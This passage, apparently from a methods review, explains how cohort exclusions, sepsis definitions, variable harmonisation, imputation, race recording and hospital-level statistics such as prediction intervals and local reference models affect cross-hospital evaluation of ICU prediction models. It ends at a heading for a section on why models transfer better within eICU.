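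A minimum length of stay also excludes a larger share of stays at some hospitals than at others. Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2023) compare stay lengths in five databases in *ricu*. The median is 0.99 days in HiRID, the Swiss database, while three-quarters of MIMIC-IV stays last longer than 1.09 days. A 24-hour minimum would therefore remove about half of HiRID stays but less than a quarter of MIMIC-IV stays. The remaining HiRID patients would be a more selected group, and any difference in performance could come from that selection.

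A model that needs several hours of data requires some minimum length of stay. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) uses data from the first 48 hours to predict death, so it excludes shorter stays and its results apply only to patients still in intensive care at 48 hours. A minimum longer than the model's data window is harder to defend, because nobody knows at the time of prediction who will stay that long.

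Requiring a particular test result can change the sample the most. In one example, Ellen and colleagues started with 17,161 eICU patients who had sepsis and no known heart disease. Keeping only those with a result for troponin, a marker of heart damage, left 1,094. The share of White patients rose from 78.0% to 85.3%, and the number of Hispanic patients fell from 666 to 11, too few to measure a subgroup gap. In a multi-hospital study, this requirement can also remove hospitals whose laboratory results never reached the database.

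### The overlap between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

If researchers train a model on MIMIC-III and test it on MIMIC-IV, some patients may be in both the training and test data, so the test may not be a true external validation. Both databases contain the Boston hospital's admissions from 2008 to 2012, as Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022) explain in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*. Patients have new identification numbers in MIMIC-IV, so analysts cannot find and remove the duplicates.

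The CareVue subset solves this by keeping only MIMIC-III patients from before the hospital changed its charting system in 2008. Some of these patients returned later and are also in MIMIC-IV, so Johnson and colleagues removed those 6,636 people. They warn that the removal raises the subset's mortality rate, because patients had to survive to return. A model could therefore appear to underestimate risk in the subset even if it was well calibrated for all patients from that period.

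Another solution is to use all of MIMIC-III but only later stays from MIMIC-IV. Pike kept MIMIC-IV stays that could not have begun before 2013. The two sets then share no stays, but they may still share patients, since someone treated in both 2010 and 2015 could be in both. Either solution still tests a model at the same hospital in a different period.

### What counts as the outcome

Death is fairly easy to define, but sepsis has several definitions in common use. Dutta and colleagues tested one model against three of them, using the same visits each time. They had trained the model on Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research. The other two were SEP-1, which is used for reporting hospital quality in the United States, and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed to track how common sepsis is.

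| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis begins at | Culture or antibiotics | Two or more signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
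| Sepsis rate, academic and community hospitals | 3.9% and 2.3% | 1.4% and 1.1% | 2.8% and 1.4% |
| AUROC, academic and community hospitals | 0.88 and 0.90 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 0.82 and 0.87 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the outcome rate. The positive predictive values and warning times are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

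Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best on Sepsis-3, where its AUPRC and positive predictive value were highest, but both measures tend to be higher when the outcome is more common. For SEP-1, the model had its highest AUROC, and its AUPRC was about 13 times what guessing would give, compared with eight times for Sepsis-3 and six times for ASE.

The choice of sepsis definition also affects comparisons between hospitals. Sepsis was twice as common at the academic hospitals as at the community hospitals under ASE, but only 1.2 times as common under SEP-1. For one model in this health system, the AUROC gap between the two types of hospital was between 0.01 and 0.05 when both used the same definition. The gap was 0.12 when the model was evaluated with ASE at the academic hospitals (0.82) and SEP-1 at the community hospitals (0.94). Two studies that each used a different definition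 could therefore report this larger gap for the same model.

Even studies that name the same definition can get very different results. Bennett and colleagues found that published estimates of the share of MIMIC-III patients with Sepsis-3 range from 11.3% to 49.1%. Some of these studies included different kinds of patient, but Bennett and colleagues argue that differences in how teams programmed the definition must also have contributed. Teams that compare hospitals should therefore run the same code at all of them.

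### Why sepsis labels depend on ordering habits

Medical records rarely show when an infection began, so automated versions of Sepsis-3 and ASE infer the timing from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. These orders depend on the doctor's judgement as well as the patient's illness. In one group of patients, doctors ordered blood cultures for about a third of those with a fever and 10% of those without (*The Diagnostic Utility of Fever in Patients With Suspected Sepsis*).

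Suppose two hospitals each have 400 patients who truly have sepsis, and at each hospital a model flags 300 of them plus 900 other patients. Patients count as having sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics for them, which happens for 360 of the 400 at the first hospital and 240 at the second. If the model flags three-quarters of the patients who count as having sepsis at each hospital, its positive predictive value is 270 out of 1,200 (22.5%) at the first and 180 out of 1,200 (15%) at the second. The model appears to raise more false alarms at the second hospital, even though the patients and the model's accuracy are the same at both.

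The false negative rate can mislead in the other direction, because it leaves out the cases that doctors overlook. If doctors at the second hospital order cultures only in obvious cases, which are also easy for the model to detect, the model will seem to miss fewer cases there.

Test ordering can change quickly, as it did when blood culture bottles ran short in 2024. *Turning Crisis into Opportunity* (Green, Ryder and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 poll sent to more than 3,100 members of an infectious-disease network. Of the 202 who responded, 129 (64%) said their hospital had limited supplies for blood cultures, and 65 (32%) said theirs was unaffected. Members whose hospitals had a shortage may have been more likely to respond, so the true share of affected hospitals could be lower.

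Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?* that doctors at two hospitals skipped blood cultures for some patients who met the SEP-1 criteria, mostly without demonstrable harm. Another study, *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction*, linked restrictions on cultures to fewer detected bloodstream infections. Any sepsis evaluation that includes the second half of 2024 should therefore check whether its hospitals had enough blood culture bottles.

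A team can show this problem by reporting how many patients at each hospital had a culture and how many received antibiotics. It can also repeat the comparison using death in hospital, which does not depend on those orders. However, local practice also affects in-hospital deaths, because some hospitals move more dying patients to hospices.

### Matching the variables

Harmonisation means mapping records from different hospitals to common variables, units and definitions. The R package ricu, by Bennett and colleagues, does this for MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb. For example, MIMIC-III records heart rate under two codes, 211 and 220045. When an analyst requests heart rate, ricu combines the values from both codes, drops any outside the range of 0 to 300, and converts the times to a common format. The same request works for the other databases.

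The program covers 119 such variables, though not all are available in every database. Londschien and colleagues used data from an extended version of this work for their nine databases. reprodICU, a newer program from the Charité hospital in Berlin, covers seven databases and 136 variables.

These programs save a great deal of work, but analysts still have to check what each variable means:

- When there are several values in one time step, ricu takes the median unless told otherwise. This suits heart rate but not drug doses. A patient given 4, 6 and 10 units of insulin within an hour would appear to have received 6 units instead of 20.
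- MIMIC-IV typically has one heart rate reading an hour, eICU has 12 and AmsterdamUMCdb has 60. The highest of 60 readings will usually be above a single reading, so "maximum heart rate" means something different in each database. (How often staff take measurements can also make a model transfer badly, which is a separate problem.)
- MIMIC-III keeps the true day of the week, but MIMIC-IV does not. Code that identifies weekend admissions will run on both and give meaningless answers in MIMIC-IV.

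Some variables cannot be matched between databases. Pike could not define an episode of mechanical ventilation in eICU comparable to one in MIMIC, so the shared model left out ventilation and everything calculated from it. The model also left out the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness by scoring eye, verbal and movement responses. The databases differed in which of the three scores they contained, how they coded them and how they handled responses staff could not assess.

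The last difference matters because a patient with a breathing tube cannot speak. One hospital may record the lowest verbal score, 1, while another leaves the score blank and an analyst fills in the normal score, 5. The same patient's total would then differ by four points on a scale from 3 to 15. Leaving out such a variable makes the comparison fairer, but the team then tests a different model from the one a hospital would use.

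### Filling in missing values

No patient has every test. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) lacked the information needed to score liver function for 58% of its MIMIC-IV patients. Many models need a complete set of values, so analysts fill the gaps with estimates (imputation). Dutta and colleagues used a simple rule, assuming that patients with a blank oxygen entry were breathing room air, which is reasonable only if staff reliably record oxygen when they give it.

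The choice of imputation method can change a subgroup gap while leaving overall performance almost the same. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* on 36,296 adults from MIMIC-III, using 67 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict death in the following seven days. They assumed that the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk would receive priority care, and measured how often the model left out patients who died.

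Filling missing values with the average for all patients gave an AUROC of 0.745, and using separate averages for Black and non-Black patients gave 0.744. But the false negative rate was lower for Black patients than for other patients with the overall average, and higher with separate averages. The test set had only about 3,600 patients, so the rate for Black patients is based on few deaths, and chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, a team that tried only one method would have reported a difference without knowing that the other method reversed it.

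It may seem surprising that using a group's own average can make its data worse. When an analyst replaces all the missing values in a group with one number, the average squared error is:

(number filled in − true average of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values

Only the first part depends on the number filled in. Suppose doctors measure lactate, which rises in severe illness, only in the sickest Black patients. Their recorded values average 4, the average for all patients is 3, and the untested Black patients have a true average of 1.5. Filling in 4 makes the first part (4 − 1.5)² = 6.25, while filling in 3 makes it (3 − 1.5)² = 2.25. Analysts can't do this calculation with real data because they don't know the missing values, so Jeanselme and colleagues recommend trying several methods of filling them in and reporting how the gaps change.

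Adding inputs that marked which tests were missing raised the AUROC to about 0.785 but also widened the AUROC gap between publicly and privately insured patients. In a multi-hospital study, researchers must also decide which data to use to estimate missing values. If they use averages from MIMIC, most patients at a hospital that seldom orders a test will be assigned the Boston average. Using each hospital's own average instead adapts the data to the new hospital, which the researchers should report.

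### Recording race and ethnicity

In MIMIC-III and eICU, an administrator typically asks the patient or a relative which ethnicity the patient identifies with, or copies it from earlier records, according to Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021) in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*. The mix of these sources can differ between hospitals, and copied entries may never have been checked.

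The categories also differ. US federal guidance treated Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race until March 2024, when it combined them in one question with Hispanic as one of the categories. Dutta and colleagues report race and ethnicity separately, while studies of eICU and MIMIC usually list Hispanic beside Black, White and Asian. A Black Hispanic patient would count as Black where race is recorded separately, but might count only as Hispanic in a combined list. Analysts also merge categories, such as the several Black groups among the 40 ethnicity labels in MIMIC-III, which can hide differences within the merged group.

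Many patients' records lack race or ethnicity. At Mass General Brigham, race was unknown for 13.9% of visits and ethnicity for 3.5%. These patients were not a random sample. Under Sepsis-3, 2.1% of visits with unknown race and 4.3% of those with unknown ethnicity involved sepsis, compared with 2.9% of all visits. Excluding visits with unknown race would raise the overall sepsis rate to 3.1%, while excluding those with unknown ethnicity would lower it slightly. The effect could be larger at a single hospital where staff often leave the field blank. Keeping "unknown" as a separate group lets readers see how the model performs for these patients.

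Published exclusion figures can understate how much of a database a study left out. Sarkar and colleagues excluded patients who had unknown ethnicity, belonged to smaller groups such as Native Americans, were outside the age range or lacked a valid prediction. They kept 71.2% of episodes in MIMIC-III, which includes many newborns, and 82.8% in eICU. But the eICU figure implies a starting total of about 148,000 episodes, and the full database has more than 200,000, so they analysed about 61% of it.

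The European databases probably lack a race field because of both legal restrictions and local custom. *Sharing is caring* reports that public databases differ in how they approach legal restrictions, and European Union law allows organisations to process data on ethnic origin only under specific exceptions. Londschien and colleagues listed sex, age, weight and height as patient characteristics when they combined European, US and Chinese databases. Such pooled data still allow comparisons by sex and age.

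### What to look for in a methods section

Reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI, which covers prediction models, ask researchers to describe their patients and how they handled the data. For a comparison between hospitals, a reader should be able to find:

- the release of each database, and how the team kept the same people out of the training and test sets
- the number of patients and outcome events left at each hospital after every exclusion, starting from the full database
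- the time at which the model makes its prediction, the minimum stay and the rule for repeat stays
- the code for the outcome, the moment at which the outcome begins and, for sepsis, each hospital's rates of cultures and antibiotics
- the unit, time window and summary used for each variable, and any variables that the team could not match
- the share of values missing by hospital and patient group, the source of the estimates that replaced them, and the subgroup gaps under at least one other method
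- who recorded race and ethnicity, which original labels went into each group, and the number of unknowns and their outcomes at each hospital

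## Measuring performance across hospitals and regions

Once the hospitals' records match, a team must decide which hospitals will train the model, which will test it, and how to combine the results. An AUROC of 0.85 might describe the model's performance for new patients at the training hospitals, at a typical new hospital, or for a typical patient in a large group of hospitals. The same model can score very differently on each.

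### Which hospitals train and which test

The simplest design is to train a model at one hospital and test it at the others, as Singh and colleagues did with eICU hospitals. Repeating this with each hospital as the training site gives a grid of results, which can show that a model transfers well in one direction and badly in the other. Four hospitals give 12 transfers, but the 12 tests are not independent, because three models are tested on each hospital's patients. A model that is already finished, like the Epic Sepsis Model, can be tested at every hospital.

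In a second design, the team trains the model on all the hospitals except one, tests it on that one, and repeats until each hospital has been held out once. This comes closest to the situation of a hospital considering a model built from many other hospitals' data. Everything the team learns from data has to come from the training hospitals, including the choice of variables, the averages that fill in missing values and the alert threshold. Otherwise the held-out hospital's data will have influenced the model before the test.

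Holding out one hospital at a time means training a hundred models for a hundred hospitals, so teams often hold out groups of hospitals instead. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) trained a mortality model on half of the 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 eligible stays, then tested it separately at each hospital in the other half.

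Holding out a whole region during training tests whether a model works there without having learned from what the region's hospitals share, such as referral patterns or state rules. The main weakness of this test is the small number of regions. The eICU database has only four, so its results are a poor guide to performance in another region. A regional average can also hide large differences between hospitals, so each hospital's results should appear beside it.

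### Why random patient splits flatter a model

Many studies pool the patients from all their hospitals and assign them to training or testing at random. Every test patient then comes from a hospital that also supplied training patients.

Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and 5% die at one and 15% at the other. A model's predictions depend only on which hospital a patient is in, and it gives every patient that hospital's death rate. Within either hospital, all the scores are equal and the AUROC is 0.5. But on a random split of the pooled patients, the expected AUROC is 0.64, because patients who died are more likely than survivors to have been at the second hospital. The random split would not reveal that the model is useless at a third hospital.

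Real models can do this without a field for the hospital's name, because the data reflect local routines. *Prediction across healthcare settings* (Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples from work on predicting which emergency patients will be admitted. At one hospital, an order for a calcium test was a strong predictor because staff included it in a routine set of tests for sicker patients. At another, patients with a recorded height were more likely to be admitted, because staff measured height almost only in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder. Both patterns raise a model's score on a random split of the data but may not predict admission at other hospitals.

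A random split at a single hospital has the same problem. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, a review of models that predict death in intensive care, found higher pooled AUROCs in single-centre studies than in multicentre ones. The review suggests that single-centre studies often tested their models internally, on fairly similar patients.

In their 2025 review, Rockenschaub and colleagues compared internal and external AUROCs within each of 82 studies of intensive-care models. The external AUROC was lower by 0.037 on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052), but changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in about half the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The average loss may be larger among models that nobody has tested externally, since teams that plan an external test may take more care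 to build a model that transfers.

AUROC can also understate the practical loss when a model is used at a new hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 sepsis prediction competition in which AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, the models scored worse there than if they had made no predictions.

### Resampling hospitals as well as patients

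The bootstrap is a common way to get a confidence interval. The analyst draws patients at random from the test data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the AUROC. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

An interval that treats the hospitals as fixed shows how much the result might change with different patients from the same hospitals, but most readers want to know how much it might change with other hospitals. To estimate that, the analyst has to draw whole hospitals with replacement, keep or resample the patients within each one, and recalculate the average across hospitals.

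The margin of error for a model's average AUROC can be much wider when hospitals are resampled than when only patients are. Suppose a team tests a model at ten large hospitals. Each hospital's AUROC has a standard error of 0.009, and the true AUROCs vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.027. Resampling only patients gives a 95% margin of about ±0.006 around the average, while resampling hospitals gives about ±0.018. Adding more patients at the same ten hospitals would barely narrow the second margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten hospitals.

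Patients with several admissions cause a smaller version of the same problem. Meirman, Rokach and colleagues (2026), in *COMBIO*, resampled admissions in MIMIC-IV and warn that their intervals may be too narrow for this reason. Resampling patients instead, and keeping all of each patient's admissions together, avoids this problem.

The hospital bootstrap needs a reasonable number of hospitals. With only four or eight, the resamples mostly recombine the same few results, so reporting each hospital's result with its own interval is more informative.

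### What changes when each hospital counts equally

Suppose nine small hospitals have 500 patients each and an AUROC of 0.70, and one large hospital has 20,000 patients and an AUROC of 0.85. The average AUROC is 0.82 if weighted by patients and 0.715 if each hospital counts equally.

Both averages are correct. A health ministry that wants to know how well a model ranks most of the country's patients needs the patient-weighted average. When a paper reports only that figure, its results mostly reflect its largest hospitals. A small hospital deciding whether to adopt the model would learn more from the average across hospitals, and more still from the results at hospitals like itself.

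A single AUROC calculated on all the pooled patients also compares patients who died at one hospital with survivors at another, so it partly measures the model's ability to tell hospitals apart, as in the earlier example with two death rates. That ability doesn't help staff who use a score to rank the patients on their own unit. For them, the AUROC should be calculated within each hospital and then averaged.

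Weighting hospitals equally makes the average noisier, because small hospitals have noisy results. By the standard formula, an AUROC of 0.70 at a hospital with about 1,000 patients and 108 deaths has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06. With 250 patients and 25 deaths, the margin is about ±0.12. Teams therefore often set a minimum size. Meirman and colleagues required at least 100 stays, 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without, which left 112 of 199 eICU hospitals when the outcome was mortality. The hospitals that such minimums exclude from the average are mostly small.

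### The random-effects model and the prediction interval

Hospital results differ partly because the model really works better in some places and partly by chance. A random-effects model separates the two:

hospital result = average + hospital deviation + sampling error

The hospital deviation is the true difference between a model's performance at one hospital and its average performance across hospitals. The standard deviation of these differences is called τ (tau). Measured results also include sampling error because each hospital has a limited number of patients, and the analyst can estimate the size of this error from each hospital's data. If the results vary more than sampling error can explain, the analyst estimates τ from the excess variation.

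The model also gives each hospital a weight of 1/(τ² + s²), where s is the standard error of the hospital's result. If τ is 0.027 and a hospital with 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 0.029, a hospital with 10,000 patients gets only about twice as much weight. This falls between weighting by patients and counting hospitals equally.

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average. A hospital that has not yet used the model needs the prediction interval, the range in which its own performance is expected to fall:

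average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t comes from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of hospitals minus two (some software subtracts one). Adding hospitals makes SE smaller but does not change τ, so the confidence interval can shrink towards zero while the prediction interval stays wide.

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so when values are high, analysts usually do the calculation on the log-odds scale and convert the answer back. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, did this for 34 studies. The pooled AUROC was 0.913, which is 2.35 in log-odds. The variance τ² was 0.665 and the standard error, worked back from the confidence interval, was about 0.14. The formula gives

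2.35 ± 2.04 × √(0.665 + 0.02) = 0.67 to 4.04

or an AUROC of 0.660 to 0.983 after conversion. The confidence interval was only 0.887 to 0.933. A reader who saw just that interval might expect an AUROC near 0.9 at the next hospital. If the model's assumptions hold, about one new setting in eight would have an AUROC below 0.80.

The review's interval reflects differences in models, sepsis definitions and warning times across the 34 studies, as well as differences between hospitals. It probably also overstates how well a finished model would perform at a hospital adopting it, because Lee and colleagues classify 25 of the studies as model development or internal validation, and they generally took the best or main model from studies that tested several. The repeated use of MIMIC made little difference. When Lee and colleagues kept only one study from each family of public datasets, the remaining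 22 studies had a pooled AUROC of 0.923 and a prediction interval of 0.683 to 0.985.

Meirman and colleagues give a cleaner example, since they tested one fixed formula at many hospitals. They used MIMIC-IV to find a formula that predicts death in hospital from blood results: urea nitrogen × glucose × (red cell distribution width)² ÷ albumin². They then applied it unchanged to eICU, and did the same with a second formula for sepsis. They report τ but no prediction intervals, so the intervals for their formulas in the table are calculated from their results.

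| | AI sepsis models (Lee and colleagues) | Mortality formula (Meirman and colleagues) | Sepsis formula (Meirman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 34 studies | 112 eICU hospitals | 125 eICU hospitals |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.913 | 0.704 | 0.720 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.887 to 0.933 | 0.696 to 0.711 | 0.713 to 0.727 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.660 to 0.983 | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.78 |

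The mortality formula's confidence interval is 0.015 wide, while its prediction interval is about 0.11 wide. The formula would perform at a mediocre level in some hospitals and be barely useful in others.

The raw hospital results would have exaggerated even this spread. The middle half of the hospitals had AUROCs between 0.674 and 0.725, which implies a 95% range of roughly 0.63 to 0.78 if the results follow a bell curve. Much of that wider spread is due to chance. Papers often report I², the share of the variation between results that is not due to sampling error, and here it was 55%. Because I² rises towards 100% as the samples grow, even if τ stays the same, it doesn't measure how far apart the hospitals are. τ or the prediction interval is more useful to a hospital.

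A prediction interval based on only a few hospitals gives very little information. With four hospitals, t is 4.30 instead of 1.98. If τ stayed the same and the hospitals were of average size, the mortality formula's interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.85. The estimate of τ would also be very imprecise. This is another reason to be wary of conclusions from four regions.

The same method works for other measures. Sensitivity also needs to be on the log-odds scale, and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths needs to be on the log scale. A model can have a narrow prediction interval for AUROC and a wide one for calibration, so a team should calculate both intervals.

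### Training on one database and testing on another

The most thorough comparison of public databases is Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, which appeared in *Critical Care Medicine* in 2024 as *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction*. They harmonised 334,812 stays from AmsterdamUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV, and kept 311,400 after excluding children and stays with too little data. Their neural networks used 52 variables, nearly all of them vital signs and laboratory results, to predict three outcomes:

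- death in intensive care, predicted once, after the first 24 hours
- acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, predicted every hour for the next six hours
- sepsis, also predicted every hour for the next six hours

For each outcome, they trained a model on each database and tested it on all four. They also trained models on three databases and tested them on the fourth. The table gives AUROCs for one of their three types of network. The last column gives the AUROCs for the local reference model, which was trained on the target database's own data to show what performance was attainable there.

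| Outcome | Tested on | Worst and best model from one other database | Model from the other three pooled | Local reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.753 and 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.839 |
| Death | HiRID | 0.746 and 0.808 | 0.785 | 0.859 |
| Death | eICU | 0.730 and 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.756 and 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.869 |
| Kidney injury | AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.704 and 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
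| Kidney injury | HiRID | 0.645 and 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| Kidney injury | eICU | 0.640 and 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.875 |
| Kidney injury | MIMIC-IV | 0.641 and 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.876 |
| Sepsis | AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.697 and 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.753 |
| Sepsis | HiRID | 0.672 and 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.785 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.597 and 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.741 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.657 and 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.816 |

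The largest drops in score were about 0.2. A kidney injury model from Amsterdam scored 0.885 on its own database and 0.675 on eICU. Models from the two US sources generally transferred better, especially to each other. Amsterdam's patients were very different from eICU's. Surgical admissions made up 72% of the total in Amsterdam and 19% in eICU. In the mortality analysis, 15.8% of Amsterdam patients died, compared with 5.5% in eICU.

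Some of the loss may come from differences in how the data were recorded rather than differences between patients. HiRID and eICU had no usable records of cultures, so Rockenschaub and colleagues defined suspected infection in those two databases by antibiotics alone. They dropped 80 of eICU's 208 hospitals from the sepsis analysis because those hospitals had no recorded cases. The definition of kidney injury depends partly on urine output, which HiRID stores as a rate and the other databases store as volumes, which the team had to convert. The gap between the best outside kidney injury model and the local one was largest in HiRID, where they scored 0.709 and 0.826. The difference in how the databases record urine output could explain part of that gap, though the paper does not test this.

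Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that pooled training did roughly as well as the best single database, but the result depends on the outcome being predicted. For sepsis, the pooled model scored higher than the best single-database model on all four test sets. For kidney injury, it scored lower on all four, by between 0.013 and 0.038, and for death, each model did better on two. Pooling is still the safer choice, because a team rarely knows beforehand which single database will suit a new hospital, and picking the wrong one can lead to much worse performance. On eICU, the kidney injury model trained on HiRID scored 0.640, while the pooled model scored 0.804.

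Pooling did not fix calibration, as the pooled models often overestimated risk on the database left out of training. A hospital might therefore still need to adjust the predicted risks, even where the model ranked patients well.

The team also tried five training algorithms designed to make models transfer better by favouring patterns that hold in every training database. One penalises the model if its error differs between databases, and another puts more weight on whichever database the model currently predicts worst. None gave a consistent gain over ordinary pooled training. The biggest improvement raised the AUROC for kidney injury on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, but the same algorithm cut the kidney injury AUROC on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. The algorithm that focuses on the worst-predicted database was never significantly worse than ordinary training and was significantly better in two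 of 12 tests. However, the team made 60 comparisons and counted any P value below 0.1 as significant, so chance alone would produce about six significant differences.

Three training databases may be too few for an algorithm to learn which patterns are stable. Londschien and colleagues pooled nine databases and did find gains from another method, anchor regression, mainly on the databases least like the training data.

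### The local reference model

A model that scores about the same at a new hospital as at its original one may still have transferred poorly, because the outcome may be easier to predict at the new hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues' sepsis model, trained on eICU, had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV. But sepsis was easier to predict in MIMIC-IV, where a model trained on that dataset reached 0.824. The eICU model's AUROC rose by 0.020 on MIMIC-IV but was still 0.055 below that of the model trained there. (These figures are from the paper's text and differ slightly from its full results, which the table above uses.)

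A model's drop in score at new hospitals can overstate how poorly it transfers. The mortality formula that Meirman and colleagues derived from MIMIC-IV scored 0.773 on MIMIC-IV and 0.698 on eICU, a drop of 0.075. A new formula they derived from eICU by the same method scored only 0.729 on eICU test patients. So more than half of the drop seems to arise because deaths among eICU patients are harder to predict from blood tests, although the two eICU scores come from somewhat different groups of patients.

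To build a local reference model, a team splits the target hospital's patients into two parts and trains a model on the first, with the same variables and method as the original model. It then tests the local and original models on the second part. Using the same test patients removes differences in case mix from the comparison, and the team can bootstrap the difference between the two AUROCs directly. In their 2025 review, Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting a local reference model whenever the development and test patients may not be comparable.

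A local model is a weak reference when it has too little data to train on. Amsterdam had 764 stays with sepsis, and its local model scored 0.753. Adding the other three databases to the training data raised the score to 0.808, so 0.753 was well short of what was possible. Johnson and colleagues found a more extreme case at the largest of their test hospitals. They set aside 500 patients for testing, trained local models on increasing numbers of the remaining patients, and averaged the results over 50 random reshuffles. The local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.796 with 2,400 training patients, still below the 0.849 of the model trained at other hospitals. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

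A team should therefore plot the local model's AUROC against the number of training patients. If the curve is still rising when all the training patients are included, the local model's AUROC is a minimum for what is attainable. Training on local and outside data together gives a better estimate.

A local model's high score may also come partly from patterns it wasn't meant to learn. If a hospital's sepsis labels depend on when doctors order cultures, a local model can score well by predicting the doctors' ordering habits. The outside model would then look worse than it is at finding patients with sepsis.

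### Results from separate health systems

Rojas and colleagues used CLIF to test a single-centre mortality model on recent patients in other parts of the United States. They trained the model at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago on 17,139 intensive-care admissions from 2019, 2022 and 2023, using 30 candidate predictors from the first 24 hours. They then tested it on admissions from 2020 and 2021 at Rush and the seven other health systems.

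The AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.83 across the eight systems. The three Chicago systems had the highest values: Northwestern 0.83, Rush 0.81 and the University of Chicago 0.81. (One passage in the paper gives the top of the range as 0.81, which leaves out Northwestern.) Emory and the University of Minnesota had the lowest, both 0.74. Their 95% intervals end at 0.75 and the interval for Rush starts at 0.79, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them and Rush.

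Three hospital systems in one city are weak evidence that the model works best in its home region. Without local reference models, we also cannot tell whether deaths at Emory were harder to predict or the Rush model was a poor fit for Emory.

Rojas and colleagues judged calibration partly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better. Oregon Health & Science University had the lowest score, 0.059, which they described as the best calibration, although they also reported that the model clearly overestimated mortality there. The Brier score is a poor way to compare hospitals because it depends heavily on the death rate, which ranged from 7.4% to 13% across the eight systems. Giving every patient the hospital's average risk would produce a score of 0.069 at the lowest death rate and 0.113 at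 the highest.

Net benefit varied more than AUROC. At a threshold of 30%, it was 0.025 at the University of Chicago and 0.006 at both Emory and Oregon. This is equivalent to correctly flagging 25 deaths per 1,000 patients at Chicago, and 6 at Emory and Oregon, with no false alarms. At all eight systems, using the model was better than flagging nobody, but Oregon would have overestimated its net benefit about fourfold if it had relied on the Chicago result.

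An older study of emergency departments found much larger losses. Barak-Corren and colleagues used 288,962 visits from 2017 and 2018 to predict which patients would be admitted. Two of the departments were at children's hospitals in Boston and Los Angeles, and the third was at South Shore Hospital, a general community hospital in Massachusetts. The table gives each model's AUROC at each site.

| Tested at | Local model | Model from Boston Children's | Model from Los Angeles | Model from South Shore |
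|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Children's | 0.90 | Same as local | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Children's Hospital Los Angeles | 0.93 | 0.85 | Same as local | 0.62 |
| South Shore | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.65 | Same as local |

The Boston model worked fairly well in Los Angeles, but the Los Angeles model worked poorly in Boston. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the patients who went home, the Los Angeles model also flagged 10% of the Boston patients who were admitted, which is no better than chance, while Boston's own model flagged 68%.

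Distance does not explain these results. South Shore and Boston Children's are in the same state, yet each hospital's model did worse at the other than the Boston model did across the country. The median patient age was 46 at South Shore and 6 at Boston Children's. The outcome also depends on a staff decision, and its rate ranged from 8% of visits in Los Angeles to 27% at South Shore.

Barak-Corren and colleagues recovered most of the loss with what they call calibrated models, which kept the variables chosen at one site and learned new weights for them from the target site's data. These models had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.92. The term "calibrated" is misleading because ordinary recalibration shifts and stretches the predicted risks without changing the order of the patients, so it cannot raise an AUROC from 0.62 to 0.87.

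### Why models transfer better within eICU

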